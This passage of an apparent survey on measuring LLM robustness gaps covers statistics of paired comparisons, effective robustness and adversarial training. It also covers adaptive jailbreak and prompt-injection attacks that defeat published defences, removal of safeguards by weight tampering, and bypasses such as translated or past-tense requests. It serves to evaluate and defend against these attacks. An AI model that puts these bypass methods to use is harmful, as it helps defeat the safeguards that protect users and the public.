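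Qwen and GPT differ more clearly by type of item than on average. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from the tweets, where its accuracy fell from 73% to 54%, while its score on exam questions rose by 2 points. GPT lost accuracy on all three types of item.

### How large the error is

When every item has a yes/no outcome both with and without the perturbation, the error of the gap depends on the items that changed. Let n be the number of items, b the number that got worse and c the number that improved. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

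√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The formula comes from scoring each item +1 if it got worse, −1 if it improved and 0 otherwise. The gap is the mean of these scores, and the formula is the usual standard error of that mean.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 300 harmful requests, and a perturbation makes a model comply with 10 that it used to refuse and refuse 4 that it used to answer. The gap is 6/300, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

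Comparing the same items makes the estimate of the gap much more precise. If the clean and perturbed attack success rates (ASRs) were 10% and 12% on two unrelated sets of 300 requests, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points, twice as large as with the same requests in both conditions.

In Zhao and Yang's figures, the intervals for clean accuracy and for accuracy with false claims overlap for three of the four models, although the paper reports no overlap. Overlap is the wrong test, though, because separate intervals don't account for the outcomes being paired. At most about 58 outcomes changed per model, so the paired standard error is at most 2.5 points. Even at that maximum, the interval for the accuracy loss is about 1 to 11 points for Qwen and 3 to 13 for GPT. Both models lost accuracy, but the 2-point difference between their losses could easily be chance.

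The formula is less reliable when few items change. If none of 300 items changes, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%. An exact test is safer for small counts. In the example with 10 and 4 changes, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Each model in *AgentPerturb* completed 300 perturbed runs per benchmark, but these were twelve versions of 25 tasks. A safer method is to average the gap within each task, then calculate the standard error from the 25 averages. If those averages had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 6 points.

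### How the clean score distorts the gap

**Floor effects.** A model that scores 12% cannot lose more than 12 percentage points. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one polite, random or abusive word to the end of each question. Strongly abusive words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6%. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy rose slightly from 11.1%, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This does not show that LLaMA is more robust, because it had so few correct answers to lose.

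The effects also depended on the answer format. These models had to answer in one token. When Shimgekar and colleagues let them answer freely, the effects shrank and most were no longer statistically significant.

At the other end of the scale, a model that already complies with 95% of harmful requests can get at most 5 points worse. High scores can also distort measures based on variance. *Brittlebench* calculates how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from different versions of the same question rather than from differences between questions. This share is about half for most of the open-weight models. But a model that always gets 95 of 100 questions right, and gets the other five right on half of their versions, would have a share of 51% despite an accuracy of 97.5%. Its results vary so little overall that the five unstable questions account for half of the variation.

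**Chance in the clean score.** Xu and colleagues ran each clean task only once per model. If luck raises the clean score by 5 points, it also raises the gap by 5 points. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents, but its clean score of 40.0 was the lowest of the ten models, even though it ranked third on a separate index of general capability. An unlucky clean run may have made it look more robust than it is. Repeating the clean runs would show whether this happened.

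**Memorised test items.** Models may have seen published test questions and their answers during training. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a test and can solve 60% of questions by reasoning. It scores 68% on the original test. If rewording prevents it from recognising the memorised questions, its score drops 8 points to 60%, even though it reasons just as well on the reworded questions.

One check compares scores on the original wording with scores on several paraphrases. If memorisation causes the gap, the score on the original should stand out. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found few such outliers and concluded that memorisation had little effect on their results. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-32B by at most half a point, so memorised wording probably doesn't explain their larger losses from typos. GPT-5 lost about 5 points from paraphrasing,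 but it also lost 4 when a persona was added to the prompt, which leaves the question's wording intact, so memorisation is at best a partial explanation for its losses. The check can miss memorisation when a paraphrased question still triggers the memorised answer.

Perturbing only the tasks a model has already passed can overstate the robustness gap. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each task on each attempt, and a researcher runs the test once and perturbs only the tasks it passed. The clean score on those tasks is 100% by construction, but the model would pass only about 60% of them on a second attempt even without a perturbation. A harmless perturbation would therefore appear to cause a 40-point gap. Selection also removes the tasks the model failed, where the perturbation might have helped. Rerunning the selected tasks without the perturbation gives a fair baseline.

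Xu and colleagues selected cases this way only to examine failures more closely. They read the records of all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the clean task but failed the perturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. These cases cannot show how often perturbations cause failures. The main results do not select tasks by success, although the Toolathlon results cover only the 25 of 79 tasks for which all runs finished within the computing budget.

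### Comparing a model with what its clean score predicts

Research on image classifiers faced the problem of unequal clean scores earlier. Classifiers with higher accuracy on a standard test usually also did better on photographs from a different source, so a high score on the new photographs did not necessarily indicate special robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness:

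effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

The function β gives the perturbed accuracy typical of standard models with the same clean accuracy. A positive result means the model is more accurate under perturbation than its clean accuracy predicts.

The same calculation can be applied to APEX-Agents. A straight line fitted to the ten models' scores by least squares predicts a perturbed score of about 0.798 times the clean score, minus 1.1:

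| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Relative loss | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 65.9 | +14.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 67.1 | +13.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 30.8 | +8.2 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 50.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 50.0 | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 69.1 | −22.1 |

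Kimi-K3 is the most robust model by relative loss but only third by effective robustness. Seven other models have higher perturbed scores, so a developer who expects faulty inputs would have better options. Hunyuan and Qwen rank in the same order by either measure because their clean scores are equal.

Effective robustness depends on the models used to fit β. Only ten were used here, and the line explains about half of the variation in their perturbed scores, so adding a few models could change the results noticeably. The measure also does not count robustness that comes with general improvement. If a new training method raises both scores exactly along the line, effective robustness stays the same even though the model handles perturbations better. The 2020 paper therefore adds relative robustness, which measures how much an intervention changes accuracy under the shift. None of the classifiers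 it tested did very well on both measures.

### Does robustness follow from performance?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust on a task as they master it, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Across nine open-weight models and six datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model's answers agreed across all 24 configurations.

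Much of this relationship probably comes from differences between the datasets, on which average accuracy ranged from 97% for film reviews to 45% for graduate-level science questions. Models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones, but this doesn't show which of two models with similar accuracy is more robust. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one percentage point in accuracy, but the larger model gave consistent answers to 78% of questions and the smaller one to 56%.

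The relationship also fails when performance is very low. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. It measures robustness by how little scores vary between versions of a question, so a model that gets every version wrong has a perfectly stable score. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness score, 0.63.

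The results of Xu and colleagues only partly support the argument. On APEX-Agents, the correlation between clean score and relative loss is 0.06, so better models did not lose a smaller share of their score. On Toolathlon it is −0.85, so better models did lose a smaller share. However, the models there lost between 4 and 9 points almost regardless of their clean scores, and the same number of points is a larger share of a low score. The correlation between clean score and points lost is only −0.17.

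General capability was also a weak predictor of loss under perturbation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index, but their losses on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%. In *Brittlebench*, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0%, but reduced its loss under word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The two groups tested different abilities, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed the wording of prompts without changing their meaning, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to tool use. Many of the perturbations in *AgentPerturb* remove or falsify information. A model can be excellent at a task when given correct instructions and still fail to check whether instructions are wrong. A high score on unperturbed tasks therefore doesn't justify skipping the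 robustness test, at least for agents.

### When a broken model counts as safe

The perturbed score can also be meaningless. Under W4A4 quantisation, Qwen2-7B-Instruct could barely predict ordinary text. Liu and colleagues measured its attack success rate as 0% with the HarmBench classifier and 100% with the refusal-phrase check, because gibberish neither carries out a request nor contains an apology.

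The 72.3% ASR measured by Llama Guard 3 is harder to explain, since the original Llama Guard correctly judged 99% of random harmless paragraphs. But those paragraphs were coherent. Fragments of the harmful request in the garbled replies may have led Llama Guard 3 to classify those replies as unsafe.

Training results for such a model are equally hard to interpret. Ordinary safety training lowered the clean ASR, as judged by Llama Guard, from 30.7% to 9.3%, but the ASR under W4A4 rose from 72.3% to 86.7%. Ten zeroth-order steps then lowered it to 79.3%. The measured gap grew from 42 to 77 points and then shrank to 70. Perplexity under W4A4 was still 2,887 after the last stage, so the 7-point improvement is not evidence that the model became safer to use.

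The graders can give conflicting results well before a model collapses completely. After ordinary safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 63.6 as weight noise increased from σ = 2 to σ = 3. Its ASR fell from 12.0% to 11.3% by the HarmBench classifier but rose from 10.7% to 38.0% by Llama Guard. When graders give opposite directions for a change, someone should read a sample of the replies and sort them into refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text, so that a broken model isn't counted as either safe or dangerous.

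## Perturbations the gap does not test

A robustness gap measures the loss under one family of perturbations, such as Gaussian weight noise or a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. A small gap for one family does not guarantee a small gap for another, and training that shrinks one gap can widen another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) within ten attempts.

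| Attack | Original | After extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second language model rewrites the request) | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise under GCG to a mismatch between the attack and the extra training, which used adversarial prompts written in ordinary language rather than strings of odd tokens like GCG's. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have seen an improvement and missed the rise.

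### From weights to inputs

A flat loss surface in weight space may also protect against altered inputs. A linear layer multiplies its input by its weights, so raising the input by 1% has the same effect as raising the weights by 1%. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025) extends this idea to deep networks. It also cites earlier work in which sharpness-aware training made image classifiers more robust to altered images without using any in training.

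They split a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which turns an input x into m numbers, and a last layer with weights w, which turns those numbers into probabilities ŷ₁ … ŷₖ for k classes. They measure the sharpness of the last layer by

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H) = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ),

where H is the Hessian for w alone. Their theorem limits the loss at every input ξ within distance δ of x:

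loss(ξ) − loss(x) ≤ (L² / 2r²) · κδ² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) · δ³.

L limits how fast the features can change with the input, and r is the minimum length of the feature vector. The proof rewrites the change in features as a change in the last layer's weights and then applies Taylor's formula.

The theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1, the usual negative-logarithm loss, and weights at a minimum where the slope of the loss is zero for every example. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel, but each one is zero only if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1. Otherwise a term proportional to δ remains.

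The δ³ term does not contain κ, so flattening the surface does not reduce it. With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1, L = 10, κ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the κ term is 0.01 and the δ³ term is 213. Even a perfectly flat model would therefore get no useful guarantee. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound for practical use.

It is also hard to apply to language models. The smallest possible change to a prompt is a whole token, which may be a large step. Walter and colleagues justify measuring only the last layer by showing that the earlier layers inherit their curvature from it. They note that this argument fails for transformers because attention can add curvature.

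Researchers tested the theory by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the classifiers more confident and the loss flatter, so the loss rose less under a weak attack, as predicted. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant as the image changed, then rose sharply. The distance from the original image at which this happened varied between images and was usually greater where the loss was flatter, but the flat region was still too small to prevent wrong answers.

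In a classifier of the form they analyse, however, multiplying the last layer by a positive number never changes which class has the highest probability, whether or not the image is altered. The scaled classifier has a smaller loss gap inside the flat region, but its flip rate on any set of altered images is identical to the original's.

A stronger attack pushed images across the decision boundary. Sharpness peaked around the boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss stayed high. The altered images were then in a flat region where the classifier was confident and wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the Uncanny Valley. Sharpness falls there because greater confidence shrinks the sum Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) in the formula for κ, whichever class is correct. Confidence has the same effect in the shortcut that Singh and colleagues found in language models.

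### From training attacks to new ones

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss around each training prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that this average can be far below the average over all the prompts people might write. Suppose the training prompts resemble 60% of the harmful prompts in use, and the worst-case loss is 0.1 on those and 3.0 on the rest. The developer sees a loss of 0.1 during training, but the average over all harmful prompts in use is 1.26. Searching harder around each training prompt does not help if the missing prompts lie elsewhere. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense can be enough to get past a model that resists elaborate attacks.

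Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), widens the set of training prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, to write varied prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful reply. It then perturbs those prompts' numerical representations in the worst direction it can find and trains the model to refuse anyway. A KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations close to the original.

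The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if any attack succeeded, including repeating the plain request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random alterations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst-case perturbations only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
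| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each half of the method alone gave little protection against the other kind of attack, and only the combination lowered the values in the last column. The best earlier method, MixAT, reached 77% in that column. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look suspicious, DAT lowered the compliance score from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as training on worst-case perturbations alone.

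Almost all of the improvement is on prompts written with the same technique that supplied the training data, although the harmful requests themselves were new. The main results do not include translated or past-tense requests, the examples that motivated DAT, so they do not measure whether DAT fixes them.

The choice of training prompts mattered as well as their number. Training on the 16 most effective generated prompts per request stopped 78% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per request stopped 46%.

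Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from the true average by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the two averages can never differ by more than M, so the bound is informative only when ε is below one half. The theorem assumes a value for ε, which could easily exceed one half for long texts.

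### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is an even weaker test when the attacker knows about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The original papers reported ASRs near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, the ASR for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2% on a standard set of attacks and 96% under an adaptive attack.

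The measured robustness of Circuit Breakers, a training method that redirects the activations behind harmful replies, depends heavily on the attack used. Hu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3% under GCG and 56% under random alterations, and at least one of their attacks worked on 94% of requests. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another re-test that also reached 100%, after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

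A defence can look strong in a weak test because a search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case gap. Anything that hinders the search lowers the measured gap, even if the true gap is unchanged. For example, the scaled image classifiers are almost certain of their answers, so the gradient of the loss is close to zero and gives a gradient-based attack little to follow. An attack on the original, unscaled classifiers would still find the wrong answers.

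Other defences pass because the test attacks resemble the training attacks, the attack was designed for a model without the added detector, or the search for attacks had a small budget. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people collectively found successful attacks for every scenario tested. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those scenarios.

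Adaptive tests don't prove robustness either, since a better attacker may still succeed, but developers can run them before release. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests its own detector with an adaptive attack and reports that the detector is not fully robust. Adding examples of successful evasion to the detector's training data helped, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to new attacks.

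Fixing one weakness can coincide with a new one elsewhere. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the update to Fable 5.1 cut the success rate of an adaptive search on child-safety requests from 10.17% to 5.49%, but made the model roughly ten times as vulnerable to persuasion. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends testing with both unfamiliar attacks and attacks adapted to the defence.

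### From small noise to deliberate modification

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can deliberately change them, which is a much harsher test than random noise. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures what such a person could gain. It multiplies each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is this product after someone has removed the safeguards, minus the product for the model as released.

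In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically below 5% to as much as 95%. The gap grew with model size in both the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

Larger models can have larger gaps without having weaker safeguards. If removal raised compliance from 3% to 95% in both the smallest and largest Llama models, the gaps would be 0.51 and 0.78, purely because the larger model is more accurate. A model that complies with more dangerous requests as released is less safe but, all else being equal, has a smaller gap. The product is also a rough proxy, because random guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would score 0.25.

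In one large experiment, models that were weak under one perturbation tended to be weak under others. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied five attacks on prompts and six on weights or activations, and measured how much each one raised accuracy on the forgotten material. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in these gaps.

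Fine-tuning attacks gave the best warning of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when the comparison was with prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. A small gap under fine-tuning is therefore decent evidence of a small gap under prompt attacks.

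A model can resist prompt attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks on its weights or activations. Representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on weights or activations raised it to 66%.

All 65 models come from the same original, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. In a smaller test of nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack. They did not test Gaussian weight noise, so the results do not show whether Liu and colleagues' gap predicts anything about jailbreaks or fine-tuning.

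*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye et al., 2026) proves by example that a model can pass the same static safety tests as a safe model and still become unsafe after a small internal change. The paper does not claim that such models are common.

### How much effort an attack takes

A model that complies on the first attempt counts the same towards the attack success rate (ASR) as one that complies only on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot the ASR against the average computation spent per request, counting about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token a model processes. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to reach a 50% ASR, and by the average ASR over the curve divided by computation. The second measure can still distinguish between attacks that never reach 50%.

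Attacks with the same attack success rate (ASR) can require different amounts of computation. Against the base version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, GCG and fixed templates both reached an ASR of 100%, but GCG needed 59 trillion operations to reach the halfway point and the templates needed 9 trillion.

However, a model that takes more compute to attack isn't always more resistant. Reaching 50% ASR with GCG took 20 trillion operations on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion on the one with 7 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so most of this twentyfold increase would occur even if the attack needed the same number of steps. With templates, the compute needed rose less than threefold, and the final ASR only fell from 99% to 94%.

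The absolute compute figures are uncertain. Ehghaghi and colleagues give a formula by which grading a single reply with their 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the total they report for some attacks. They also record the compute as infinite when an attack does not reach 50% within ten steps, although GCG normally runs for 500 steps.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether the resources an attack requires are the right measure. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks require more resources could protect a model just as well as making them fail. Nasr and colleagues reply in effect that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary GPUs. Attackers can also reuse earlier work. GCG prompts developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the much larger Qwen3-8B, and once someone publishes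 a working jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound covers every perturbation in a stated family, including those that no search has found. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues computed such bounds for small text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). They allowed each word in a film review to change to any of a few similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ variants.

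Their program tracks ranges instead of trying every allowed substitution. If one number in a word's representation lies between 0.2 and 0.5 for all the allowed substitutes, and the next layer doubles it, the result lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on the loss. If a loss that high would still mean a correct answer, no allowed substitution can cause a mistake. Training minimised a weighted average of this limit and the clean loss.

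Under adversarially chosen substitutions, the resulting models were right 75% of the time, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on random variants. The limits can be loose, because the ranges include combinations of values that no actual sentence produces. The program may therefore be unable to prove that a robust model is robust.

For chatbots, researchers mostly use smoothing, which needs no access to the weights. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives SmoothLLM's guarantee. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the jailbreak, at least half of ten copies will do so 99.4% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, this falls to 37%. Using ten copies means running the model ten times for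 each prompt, on inputs full of typos.

The guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. Its own guarantee assumes only that the jailbreak fails with at least a stated probability, estimated from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee holds for new attacks only if they are as fragile as the known ones.

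*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids that assumption by limiting how many tokens the attacker may change. It classifies a prompt repeatedly, each time from a random selection of its meaningful tokens, and takes the majority answer. That answer is guaranteed to be right only if more than half of the possible selections contain no altered tokens and are classified correctly. If an attacker changes 3 of 40 tokens, 41% of 10-token selections contain none of the altered tokens, which is less than the required half. With 4-token selections the figure rises to 72%, but the classifier then has to recognise a harmful request from four tokens. An attacker who rewrites the whole request changes all 40 tokens, so every selection consists of altered tokens.
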